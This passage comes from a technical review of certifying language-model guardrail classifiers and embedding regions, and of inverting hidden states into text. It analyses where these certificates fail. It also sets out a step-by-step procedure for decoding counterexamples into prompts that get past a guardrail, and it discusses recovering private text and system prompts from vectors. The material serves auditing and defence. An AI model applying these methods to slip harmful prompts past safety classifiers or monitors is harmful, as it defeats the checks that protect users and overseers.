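The estimate applies only to sentences from that generator. Casadio and colleagues tested the boxes on new variants of the questions they had used to build them, made mostly with the same kinds of edits. Some test sentences may even have been identical to sentences used to build a box, since a short question has few words to delete and usually only one way to change its tense. The results therefore give little evidence about questions that differ from all those in the dataset. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that several unseen medical questions lie outside their proved regions.

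In the later experiment, verifiability and generalisability are almost equal, probably because the test sentences were the same ones used to build the boxes. The paper drew each box around 5 character edits, 6 word edits and 5 Vicuna rewordings. The 15,530 medical test sentences are exactly 5 character edits and 6 word edits for each of the 989 questions, plus 4,651 rewordings. If these are the same sentences, each one lies in its own unfiltered box by construction, and the test mainly measures how many boxes the verifier proved. A more informative test would use questions written by people who had not seen the training set, or sentences from a generator that was not used to build the boxes.

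Even a well-designed coverage test doesn't give a guarantee for every rewording. If 70% of sampled rewordings fall inside proved regions, the other 30% have no guarantee, and an attacker can search for one of those. Only the sentences used to build the box are certain to lie inside it. The proof also covers any other sentence in the box, but sampling only estimates how common such sentences are and doesn't identify them all.

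### Whether a region can express robustness in language

The small cubes illustrate an earlier objection to proofs over balls. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that the ε-ball is the wrong specification for language. They distinguish continuous robustness, which requires the same decision at every vector in the ball, from discrete robustness, which requires it only at vectors that correspond to words. Continuous robustness is stricter because it can fail at vectors that match no word.

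They also criticize the use of a ball around each word. This allows "the movie was good" to become "the film was nice", but not "an enjoyable thriller". It may also allow changes that should alter the decision, since many embeddings place "good" and "bad" close together. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose semantic robustness instead. A linguistic rule, such as negation, generates new sentences from an original, and the model's average performance on them may fall below its usual performance by at most a small amount τ. A new sentence's correct label may differ from the original's, so the model sometimes has to change its answer.

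One experiment tested small film-review classifiers, trained with interval bounds, on sentences containing negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm. The training usually gave no improvement. For fully connected networks, accuracy on template sentences with mixed sentiment fell from 47% to 28–29%. Convolutional networks improved on negation, from 38% to 47–50%, but random guessing would reach 50%. The balls used in training had a radius of at most 0.01, while the embeddings had a diameter of about 3.17. The experiment therefore shows that robustness to tiny shifts does not make a classifier understand negation, but it doesn't test larger regions.

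Boxes around rewordings address part of this criticism. The encoder maps a whole sentence to one vector, so a box can include paraphrases with different words and lengths. Shrinking the boxes and measuring embedding error deal with sentences that should have a different label. But almost none of the vectors in a box correspond to a sentence still, and the proof can only show that the decision stays the same, not that it changes when someone adds "not".

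Whether an edit should change the decision also depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues treat negation as harmless for robot questions, because asking whether someone is not a chatbot is still a question about identity. They don't use negation for medical questions, where it would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee". Kezins and colleagues draw the same kind of rotated box inside guardrail classifiers, but they build their boxes from a collection of harmful prompts, so they don't have to choose edits.

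### Declaring the edits in advance

A certificate can state explicitly which edits it treats as harmless. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes two finite lists for each text x: Ginv(x) contains edits that keep the meaning, such as synonym replacements, and Gsig(x) contains edits that change it, such as swapping one named person for another. Each list has its own radius:

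Rinv = max over x′ in Ginv(x) of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖,  Rsig = min over x′ in Gsig(x) of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖.

The main application is document search, where a system embeds a query and ranks documents by the inner product of the query's vector with each document's vector. If a document vector d has length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|⟨E(x), d⟩ − ⟨E(x′), d⟩| ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ Rinv for every x′ in Ginv(x).

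A document whose score exceeds the search threshold by more than Rinv therefore stays above it for every listed rewording. Lean, a proof checker, verifies the calculation, but it cannot verify that the listed edits keep the meaning, so the certificate includes that as an explicit assumption.

Because the lists are finite, the encoder can process every entry, which establishes containment without sampling or an inverse map. The certificate covers only the listed rewordings. The radius mainly saves the work of comparing each listed rewording with each document directly, since the same radius applies to every document, including those added later.

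A ball around E(x) can separate the two lists only if the gap Δ² = Rsig² − Rinv² is positive. In that case, the ball of radius Rinv contains all the meaning-preserving edits and none of the meaning-changing ones. Otherwise, every ball around E(x) that contains all the meaning-preserving edits also contains at least one that changes the meaning.

Koomullil measured the gap for 209 short questions and 64 longer paragraphs from a question-answering dataset. GPT-5 wrote the edits, and three other language models checked whether each kept the meaning.

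| Encoder | Short questions with Δ² > 0 | Paragraphs with Δ² > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 29.7% | 100% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 19.6% | 98.4% |

For most short questions, then, no ball around the original can contain all the harmless rewordings and exclude every harmful edit. The encoders are highly sensitive to surface differences, and a faithful paraphrase may restructure the whole question while a negation changes only one or two words. An exploratory breakdown for text-embedding-3-large supports this explanation. The gap was positive for 96.7% of short questions when the harmless edits changed only spacing, capitalization or punctuation and the harmful ones swapped a name. It was positive for 45.0% when the harmless edits were free paraphrases and the harmful ones changed a single attribute, such as a date.

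Search results can be unstable even when the gap is positive. Paraphrasing a paragraph changed the set of ten best-matching documents in 63% of cases with one encoder and 73% with the other. Rinv poorly predicted which paraphrases would change the set. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect predictor, was about 0.15.

Casadio and colleagues may have found low embedding errors partly because their test was easy. They took wrong-class sentences from the rest of the dataset, whereas Koomullil made small changes to the text. The two results aren't directly comparable, because changing a sentence's meaning doesn't always change its class, and a box can separate points that a ball cannot. But anyone who builds such a box should also test it on sentences edited just enough to change their correct class, since these are the wrong-class sentences most likely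 to fall inside it.

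## Reading a certificate on a guardrail classifier's last hidden state

Kezins and colleagues build a region from 10,000 harmful records, to cover more than the rewordings of one known request, and try to prove that a guardrail classifier flags every vector in it. They also report their classifiers' accuracy and which known prompts the classifiers miss, so we can check what each verdict establishes about text.

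### The classifiers and the region

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For training they used the dataset that Ghosh and Varshney introduced in *Aegis2.0* (2025), which contains 34,248 exchanges between people and language models and covers 12 categories of hazard. The encoder turns an exchange into one vector x, the last hidden state at the final token (or at the first token in BERT). The head then computes

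f(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z),

and flags the exchange as harmful if f(x) is above a threshold τ. The proofs concern only this head. They leave the encoder untouched and take its outputs as given.

The harmful records come from a different dataset, *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), which contains 274,186 statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups. The researchers prompted GPT-3 with lists of toxic or benign examples and labeled each new statement toxic or benign to match the list in its prompt. In the records that Kezins and colleagues print, the list appears as a user's prompt and GPT-3's continuation as the reply.

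They ran 10,000 records labelled harmful through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting hidden states, with the axes rotated as in *ANTONIO* (2023), the earlier tool from Casadio and colleagues. They also drew a separate box around each cluster of records and fitted a probability distribution to the same states.

### The lowest score in a box

The function σ always increases, so f(x) is above τ exactly when the raw score w·x + b is above t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)). To verify a box, we need the lowest raw score in it.

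The raw score adds up one term, wᵢxᵢ, for each coordinate. In a box, each coordinate can take any value between its limits lᵢ and uᵢ, whatever the others are, so we can minimise each term separately. If wᵢ is positive, the term is smallest at lᵢ. If wᵢ is negative, it is smallest at uᵢ. For example, a coordinate between 1 and 3 with a weight of −2 contributes at least −6, which it reaches at 3. The minimum is therefore

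z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If z_min is above t, the head flags every vector in the box and the answer is UNSAT. Otherwise, the corner that produces z_min is a counterexample and the answer is SAT. Apart from rounding, the formula is exact for the head. It needs two multiplications per coordinate, or 8,192 for Llama-3.1-8B. For a rotated box, wᵢ is the weight along the rotated axis.

Interval bound propagation computes this same lower bound for a single affine layer, so the upright toy box again gets SAT, with a lowest margin of −0.3.

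### A probability over a fitted distribution

A box treats all its vectors alike, including those in corners far from any prompt's hidden state. Kezins and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the harmful states as K overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Cloud c has a weight π_c, a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how the coordinates vary together.

If we draw x from cloud c, the raw score is a weighted sum of jointly normal coordinates, so it is also normal. Its mean is w·μ_c + b and its variance is wᵀΣ_c w. The probability that it exceeds t follows from the standard normal distribution function Φ, and adding up the clouds gives

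P = Σ π_c Φ((w·μ_c + b − t) / √(wᵀΣ_c w)).

P is the probability that the head flags a random vector from the fitted mixture. Almost no such vector comes from a text. For P to estimate the share of harmful prompts that the classifier catches, the mixture must describe those prompts' raw scores well. P also doesn't measure how well the classifier does against an attacker, who picks prompts deliberately.

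A poor fit can change the result considerably. If we fit one cloud to the three toy texts, the raw score has a mean of 0.567 and a standard deviation of 0.249, and P is about 99%. A diagonal covariance matrix treats the coordinates as unrelated, but in these texts z2 tends to fall when z1 rises, which keeps their sum stable. Ignoring this relationship raises the standard deviation to 0.550 and lowers P to 85%, though the head and the texts are the same. Kezins and colleagues had to use a diagonal matrix for Llama-3.1-8B because a full one has more than 8 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from 10,000 records.

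### The results

The paper chooses two thresholds using 100 harmful and 100 benign ToxiGen records. The optimal threshold gives the best balance between catching harmful records and passing benign ones. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score of any harmful test record, so it catches all 100. AUC is the probability that a random harmful record scores higher than a random benign one.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
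|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9560 | 0.8229 | 0.9937 |
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Harmful test records flagged, optimal | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| Benign test records flagged, optimal | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| Benign test records flagged, pessimistic | 59 | 83 | 3 |
| Single box and clustered boxes, both thresholds | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Mixture coverage, optimal | 55% | 90% | 80% |
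| Mixture coverage, pessimistic | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 records | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The mixture figures don't match the test results. Llama-3.1-8B has the best test results but lower coverage than GPT-2. Llama's threshold equals the lowest of 100 harmful test scores, so on average only about 1% of similar records should score lower. If 20% did, as the mixture implies, the chance that all 100 test records reach the threshold is 0.8^100, or about 2 × 10^−10. Either the test records differ from the 10,000, or the diagonal mixture fits the scores poorly.

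BERT's mixture has a single cloud, so coverage of 55% means the average raw score of the 10,000 records is barely above the threshold. A minority of very low scores could pull the average down that far while most records stay well above the threshold, and a symmetric bell curve would then understate the share that BERT flags. The 100% at the pessimistic threshold must be rounded, because a normal distribution always has some probability on both sides of a threshold. BERT also gave at least one of the 10,000 records a score of 0.070, well below the pessimistic threshold of 0.13.

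Counting how many of the 10,000 records score above the threshold would avoid the problem and requires no mixture. Kezins and colleagues give the lowest score for each classifier but not this count. Reports should also give coverage alongside false alarms, since lowering the threshold raises coverage. GPT-2 reaches 98% coverage at a threshold where it flags 83 of the 100 benign records.

### Why every box returned SAT

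A box contains every point used to build it, so one misclassified record is enough to force SAT. Each classifier gave at least one of the 10,000 records a score far below both thresholds, so SAT was certain for the single boxes before anyone applied the formula. Building the boxes already required running the encoder on every record. Applying the head to each hidden state adds negligible computation and finds the same failures, along with the texts that cause them.

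Kezins and colleagues argue from the low-scoring records that the SAT results are not just artefacts of an oversized region. This is correct for the single boxes. But the evidence that a text can get past the classifier comes from running known prompts, which is ordinary testing, so it doesn't support their broader conclusion that verification exposed failures that testing alone would have missed.

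The results for the clustered boxes are less clear because HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm, leaves outliers unclustered, and the lowest-scoring records may be among them. If so, some of these boxes may have failed only at vectors that no prompt produces. The paper gives one verdict per set of boxes, so we also don't know how many failed.

The verifier would probably have returned SAT for large boxes even if the classifiers had flagged all 10,000 records. If the raw score depends equally on 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, the lowest score among 10,000 records is typically about 3.85 standard deviations below the average. The worst corner of the box combines the worst value of every coordinate, which puts its score about 3.85 × √4,096, or 246, standard deviations below the average. The number is smaller for real heads because they weight some directions more than others,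 but a classifier could still catch every known prompt by a wide margin and fail at the corner.

There may be no prompt whose hidden state is near that corner. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied boxes around the hidden states of image classifiers and called a corner unsupported if no training image's hidden state falls in it. They had difficulty producing natural-looking images for unsupported corners and instead retrained the later layers to report low confidence there. A box in 4,096 dimensions has 2^4096 corners, so almost all of them are unsupported with 10,000 records.

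A tighter region, such as the convex hull of the records, would exclude the corners, but with this linear head a proof over the hull would show little more than scoring the records directly. The lowest score in the hull is always the score of one of the records, so the verifier returns UNSAT exactly when the classifier flags every record used to build the hull. Leaving out the misclassified records therefore guarantees UNSAT for any linear head, however poor the classifier is.

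### The failing part of the box

With a linear head, there is no uncertainty about which vectors it misses. They are all the vectors whose raw score is t or lower, and they lie on one side of a flat boundary. The failing part of a box is the slice on that side:

F = {x in the box : w·x + b ≤ t}.

SAT means that F is not empty. Whether a user can exploit the failure depends on whether any harmful prompt has its hidden state in F. In the upright toy box, no text has its hidden state in F. In the single boxes of the guardrail study, F contains the hidden states of known harmful prompts, so a user can exploit the failure. The worst corner is only one point of F, and a harmful prompt's hidden state anywhere else in F is an equally good witness.

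A text witness must also be harmful, and a box around harmful records can enclose benign ones. Kezins and colleagues tested this by building boxes from 9,900 harmful records and checking them against 100 new harmful and 100 benign ones. They report a precision of 56% for GPT-2's single box. Under any common meaning of precision, the box contained at least 44 of the 100 benign records. To get UNSAT for such a box, GPT-2 would have to flag all the benign records inside it. So part of F may hold benign statements that the classifier is right to let through, and SAT is the better answer for that part.

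The labels need checking for the same reason. One published failure pairs a list of sexist stereotypes with an innocuous reply about local news articles. Whether it counts as a miss depends on whether the classifier is meant to judge the prompt or the reply. Hartvigsen and colleagues checked labels on a small sample of the generated statements. Annotators rated as toxic 67.7% of those written from toxic prompts by the standard method and 40.3% of those written by a method designed to fool classifiers. If a record is in fact harmless, a correct low score would still force SAT. An auditor should therefore read the low-scoring records before counting them as failures.

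Existing rules for verifiers don't require a counterexample to be a text. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a specification in the competition describes a counterexample, so "satisfiable" (SAT) is the bad outcome. When tools disagree, the one that answers SAT must supply an input that meets the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it to confirm the failure. One benchmark has 1,080 boxes around sentence embeddings, built with the method of Casadio and colleagues. The two best tools settled all of them, with 418 UNSAT and 662 SAT. But a counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers, and nobody has to show that a sentence produces it. For a guarantee about text, the equivalent rule would require a prompt that causes the failure when run through the tokenizer, the encoder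 and the head.

### What UNSAT would have meant

An UNSAT result for one of these boxes would have proved that the classifier flags every text whose hidden state falls inside the box. This includes texts of any length or wording, even ones nobody has written yet. But the proof doesn't list those texts, and checking whether the box covers a new prompt takes almost as much computation as classifying the prompt.

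The box would also have missed most harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's single box enclosed all 9,900 harmful records used to build it, but only 23% of new ones. Several smaller boxes raised this to at most 28%. The number of dimensions explains much of the low figure, although Kezins and colleagues attribute it to how the larger model spreads harmful content across its representation space. A new record falls outside the box if it sets a new high or low in even one coordinate. The chance of this is about 2 in 9,901 for each coordinate. With 4,096 independent coordinates, only (1 − 2/9,901)^4096, or 44%, of new records would stay inside. With 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, the figure is 86%, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues measured for GPT-2. Llama's result is lower than 44% probably because they also fitted the rotation to the 9,900 records, which makes the box tighter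 around those than around new ones.

This is also why the classifier can have an AUC of 0.9937 while the box has a recall of 23%. The AUC measures how well the classifier ranks harmful records above benign ones, and the recall measures how much of the harmful data the box contains. If the box had been certified, the proof would have applied to about a quarter of new harmful ToxiGen records. An ordinary test on 100 such records gives more information about prompts of that kind. An attacker could still use any harmful prompt whose state lies outside the box.

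Boxes of this kind can be more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, draw boxes around the hidden states of correctly classified training images and warn when a new image falls outside the boxes for its predicted class. The system already runs the network, so the check adds very little computation. They caution that falling inside a box does not prove that an image belongs to the class. A monitor using Llama's box would also flag 77 of 100 new harmful records as unfamiliar.

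### What the stated limits mean for an auditor

Kezins and colleagues note that their regions cover only the kinds of harm in the records used to build them. A certificate from this study would cover toxic statements about 13 groups, but not requests about weapons, private data or self-harm. An auditor should insist that the claim include the dataset's name, because "certified on harmful prompts" suggests much broader coverage. The researchers also trained the classifiers themselves, so the results don't transfer to any deployed guardrail.

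They also acknowledge that boxes fit poorly and full covariance matrices become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. An auditor can't detect either problem from the verdict alone. Before relying on UNSAT, an auditor should ask what share of new harmful prompts, preferably from another source, falls inside the region. For a mixture, the auditor should first ask for the share of real prompts above the threshold.

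The proof is also limited to the head. It does not restrict how far the encoder moves a hidden state when someone rewords a prompt, so even UNSAT would not show that the classifier withstands rewording. Nor does the proof cover the language model behind the guardrail. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers that read hidden states in four families of open models, and concludes that a classifier's ability to recognise harmful requests is not enough to show that it predicts whether the model will respond safely.

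Kezins and colleagues state that nobody can decode a counterexample into a prompt, but whether that is true depends on what information the hidden state retains. If the only evidence for a SAT result is a corner of the box, an auditor should record a defect in the classifier head and leave open whether any user can trigger it.

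## Recovering a text from a hidden state

Kezins and colleagues call it "fundamentally impossible" to turn a counterexample back into a prompt, because the hidden state compresses the whole context. Other researchers have recovered prompts from hidden states, usually to find out how much private text a leaked vector reveals. What each method can do with a counterexample depends on how many vectors it needs and whether it returns the exact text, a similar text or only a description.

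### One token at a time

SIPIT, the algorithm that failed on steered states, is the work of Nikolaou and colleagues. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of the prompt, all taken from the same layer. Since no state in a decoder-only model depends on later tokens, SIPIT can recover the prompt from left to right:

1. Take a candidate token, add it to the tokens recovered so far, and run the model.
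2. Compare the resulting state at the new position with the observed one.
3. If they match within a tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise, try another candidate.

With probability one, only the correct token matches the hidden state at each position, by the same argument that shows the map from whole prompts to hidden states is injective. The search therefore ends after at most T × |V| tests for a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V|. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million tests, while there are about 10^94 possible prompts of that length.

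The observed states may contain small errors. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two different tokens would produce at the current position. If the observed state is less than Δ/2 from the right token's state, then by the triangle inequality it is more than Δ/2 from every other token's state, so SIPIT still picks the right token. Δ depends on the position and on the tokens before it.

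The order in which candidates are tried determines how long the search takes. SIPIT uses gradients to try promising tokens first. Nikolaou and colleagues compared it with a version that picks candidates at random and with HardPrompts, an earlier method that uses gradients to find prompts with a desired effect. The comparison used GPT-2 Small's hidden states for 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random tokens.

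| Method | Recovery | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 100% | 28 seconds |
| SIPIT with random order | 100% | 3,890 seconds |
| HardPrompts | 0% | 6,133 seconds |

The zero for HardPrompts is unsurprising, since its authors designed it to find effective prompts and not to reproduce a particular one.

SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from Mistral-7B and from Llama-3.1-8B, both with weights rounded to 4 bits. It took 112 seconds per prompt on average for Mistral and 549 for Llama, and tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as evidence that SIPIT tolerates noise. But if the same rounded model produced both the observed states and the candidates' states, there was no noise between them. In that case the experiment shows that SIPIT works on larger models, but only the proof supports the tolerance of Δ/2.

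### A slower search that measures its own errors

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also start from the last-layer states at every position and work from left to right. At each position, they begin with an arbitrary input vector and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's state is close to the observed one. The resulting vector usually matches no token. They list the nearest tokens in the embedding table only after the adjustment ends, then run the model on each in turn and keep the first one that reproduces the observed state. If none does, they keep the nearest token.

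They tested this on GPT-2 Small with ten-token prompts from C4, a large collection of web text, and from Wikipedia:

| Source | Maximum steps per token | Tokens on the list | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 10.0% |
| C4 | 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

The rise from 66.9% to 97.5% came with both a longer list and twice as many steps. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the longer list, but in a separate test, 2,000 steps with the shorter list gave about 84%. The longest list also covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so at difficult positions the method comes closer to trying every token. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate gradient setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

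The slower method does provide a clear measure of error. After choosing a token, Słowikowski and Majewski run the model on it and record how far the new state is from the observed one. For prompts recovered exactly, the accumulated error stays around 10^−11. After one wrong token it jumps, and it keeps growing because every later state depends on the mistake. By the end of the prompt, the error is about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones, so one can recognise a failure without knowing the original text. SIPIT has a similar check built in, because it accepts only tokens whose state matches the observed one.

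Most errors involve very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the adjusted vector is enough to select the wrong one. Names, digits and technical terms are easier to recover. If the purpose is to find a text that a classifier gets wrong, a misplaced comma may not matter, but the only way to find out is to run the classifier on the recovered text.

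### Inverters that start from a single vector

A classifier head takes one vector as input, so a verifier's counterexample is also a single vector, which is the case studied in work on sentence embeddings. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, which trains a model to guess the text behind an embedding and then correct the guess repeatedly until the guess's embedding is close to the target. It recovers text very accurately, but each encoder needs its own inverter. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) reports that training one takes 5 million pairs of passages and embeddings and two days on four GPUs, and that adding noise to the embeddings makes the inverter less effective.

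ZSinvert needs no inverter trained for the particular encoder, only the ability to run that encoder on chosen texts. A language model proposes 30 likely next tokens for each of up to 30 partial texts. The encoder embeds every extended text, and the search keeps the 30 whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the target. The first round uses the prompt "tell me a story", and later rounds prompt the model for sentences similar to the best one so far. A separate correction model then predicts the original wording from the candidates. Inverting a 32-token passage takes about 90 seconds on one GPU.

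The correction step has opposite effects on the two measures that Zhang and colleagues report. F1 measures how many words the result shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Encoder | F1, before → after correction | Cosine similarity, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GTR | 31.8 → 54.4 | 0.937 → 0.874 |
| GTE-Qwen | 23.0 → 50.4 | 0.903 → 0.808 |
| Contriever | 59.0 → 59.5 | 0.897 → 0.814 |
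| GTE | 38.1 → 52.9 | 0.972 → 0.944 |

Correction brings the text closer to the original wording but moves its embedding away from the target. Someone who wants to read a stolen email will usually prefer the corrected version. A counterexample has no original wording to recover, so it makes more sense to skip the correction and keep the text whose embedding is closest to the target.

Even the uncorrected texts are not very close, since a cosine similarity of 0.937 between vectors of length 1 corresponds to a distance of about 0.36. A classifier can easily make different decisions for two vectors that far apart. Such texts can still reveal what a message is about. With one encoder, a language model judged that 92% of reconstructed emails leaked information about the original, although their F1 score was only 21.6.

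Recovery from output probabilities turns out to be a single-vector method too, at least in its simplest form. A language model computes the probability of each next token i from the last hidden state h by taking the inner product wᵢ·h, where wᵢ is a stored vector for that token, and then applying softmax. Comparing two tokens cancels the softmax's normalizing constant:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h.

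If the hidden state h has D coordinates, D + 1 suitable next-token probabilities give D linear equations, which are enough to determine h. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compress the probabilities before passing them to a trained inverter. When the inverter sees only the probabilities for the first generated token, its input contains the same information as the prompt's last hidden state.

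From this information alone, the inverter exactly recovered 24.3% of held-out instructions given to Llama 2 Chat. It had trained on about 2 million similar instructions, and it did much worse on other kinds of prompt, recovering 3.2% of coding tasks and 1.5% of prompts from a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm. Using the probabilities for 64 generated tokens raised the three figures to 51.1%, 60.5% and 13.0%. A model's written output is less informative than its probabilities. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier inverter using only written output exactly recovered 4% of user prompts and none of the hidden system prompts that developers give their models.

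### Descriptions of a vector

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that explains hidden states in words. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. One turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other approximately reconstructs the hidden state from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The trained pairs account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

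Giving the description to Claude as a prompt would not reproduce the state it describes. In one example, the prompt asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, about someone grabbing a carrot. The description of the state at the end of that line mentions humorous verse and an ending that probably involves a rabbit. If Claude were given this description as a prompt, the result would be the hidden state of a text about poems. The accurate reconstruction comes from a second network trained for that purpose, so it doesn't show that the description would work as a prompt.

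Descriptions can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description may name a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. The general theme is usually right, so an auditor could use a description to guess which kinds of prompt to test. But the describing model learned only from the states of real texts, and it produces fluent text for any vector, including one that no prompt produces, so its description of a counterexample could be badly wrong.

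Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more work into monitors that read hidden states directly, because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Some of these monitors rely on tools that translate hidden states into text, although the team doesn't yet consider those tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Picking up the right theme often enough can make a monitor useful, but it isn't enough for a text witness, which has to produce the wrong decision when someone submits it.

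*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) comes closer to this requirement. Feng trains a language model to write texts whose hidden states point in a given direction, rewarding it for the cosine similarity between the text's hidden state and that direction. Anyone can check the result by running the original model on the text. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method matched new hidden states better than searching a collection of texts or using a natural language autoencoder.

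Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, but a classifier's decision may depend on that length. In the toy example, the counterexample (1.4, 1.8) has a score of 3.2, below the threshold of 3.5. A text at (2.8, 3.6) would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the counterexample, but its score would be 6.4, so the head would classify it correctly. A search for a witness with this method should therefore also compare lengths, or run the head on each candidate text's vector.

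### Why a counterexample is hard to decode

The methods behave differently when no text produces the vector they receive:

| Method | Input | Output for a real text's states | Output for a vector no text produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | states at all positions | the exact text | no match |
| Gradient search | states at all positions | often the exact text | a text with a large measured error |
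| vec2text | one embedding | the exact text or a similar one | a guess outside its training data |
| ZSinvert | one embedding | a similar text | the closest text the search finds |
| Inverter for output probabilities | probabilities for one or more tokens | sometimes the exact text | a guess outside its training data |
| Feng's model | one direction | a text with a similar direction | the same, perhaps with a poorer match |
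| Natural language autoencoder | one hidden state | a description | a description that may be meaningless |

Kezins and colleagues attribute the difficulty of recovering a multi-token prompt from its last hidden state to compression, but compression doesn't account for the difficulty or make recovery impossible. They trained their Llama classifier on inputs of up to 1,024 tokens. There are about 10^5231 token sequences of that length, and the hidden state can take roughly 10^19728 values at 16-bit precision, so every input can have its own state. By the injectivity theorem, every input does have its own in an idealized decoder-only model. Nazir and colleagues also recovered about a quarter of their test prompts exactly from information equivalent to one such state.

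Recovering a text from a hidden state is still hard to do reliably. SIPIT can confirm each token before moving to the next because it has a separate state for every position. If we have only the last state but know every token except the final one, one round of SIPIT can find that token in at most 128,256 tests for Llama-3.1. If the last two tokens are unknown, there are about 16 billion pairs, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 190 days. Each further unknown token multiplies the work by 128,256. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for working from the last state alone to future work. Even the theorem doesn't apply to the BERT classifier, because every position in BERT can receive information from later ones.

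When a counterexample comes from a box, it is the worst corner, which usually combines limits set by different records. Kezins and colleagues are right that nobody can recover a prompt from such a vector, but the reason is that almost certainly no prompt produces it, so even exact decoding would fail.

Kezins and colleagues advise treating verification results as sensitive, but they also argue that exploiting a counterexample directly is "non-trivial" because nobody can decode it. This is fair for the corner of a box, but not for the hidden state of a real prompt that gets past the classifier, because an attacker might recover the prompt if that state were published. Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating last-layer states as no less sensitive than the text itself.

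An attacker doesn't need an exact inverse either, because approximate decoding might find some other harmful text in the failing part of the box.

### Decoding a candidate and checking it

Approximate decoding gives sound results as long as the last step is an ordinary run of the classifier:

1. Decode the counterexample, or another misclassified vector in the region, into a candidate text.
2. Check that the guarantee is supposed to cover the candidate. For a set of permitted edits, it must be in N(s). For a guardrail, it must actually be harmful.
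3. Submit the candidate as a string, so that it passes through the deployed tokenizer, the encoder and the head.
4. If the decision is wrong, the candidate is a text witness. If the decision is right, try another candidate.

The third step starts from the string because a decoder may return a token sequence that the tokenizer would never produce, and the sequence the tokenizer does produce for that string may lead to a different decision.

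A witness found this way is conclusive even if the decoder is unreliable. The text doesn't have to be close to the counterexample, or even inside region R, because the second and third steps test it directly. Reports of a SAT result should include the text and its score so that others can repeat the run.

In the toy example, the counterexample is the corner (1.4, 1.8). The nearest text is C, at a distance of 0.6, so a decoder that looks for the closest match returns C. C scores 3.8, and the head classifies it correctly. This result alone would not rule out a witness, because A or B, the other two allowed texts, could still be one. We know there is none only because we can run them too.

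With a linear head, we can calculate how accurate the decoding must be to guarantee a wrong decision. Suppose that the counterexample's raw score is m below the threshold. Moving a distance d changes the raw score by at most ‖w‖d, where w is the head's weight vector. Any text whose representation lies within

m/‖w‖

of the counterexample therefore gets the wrong decision too. For the corner in the toy example, m is 0.3 and ‖w‖ is √2, so a text within 0.212 would be certain to fail. C is almost three times as far away. A text outside this distance may still fail, depending on the direction in which it lies.

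This creates a trade-off in choosing which vector to decode. The worst corner has the largest m and so tolerates the largest decoding error, but it may be far from every text. We could instead start from a known text and move its representation just past the decision boundary. That vector is close to a real text, but decoding it is likely to return the text we started with. For example, the boundary point nearest to A is (1.75, 1.75), and the text closest to that point is A. SIPIT also usually returned the original text when Mishra and colleagues forced it to choose the nearest tokens for steered states.

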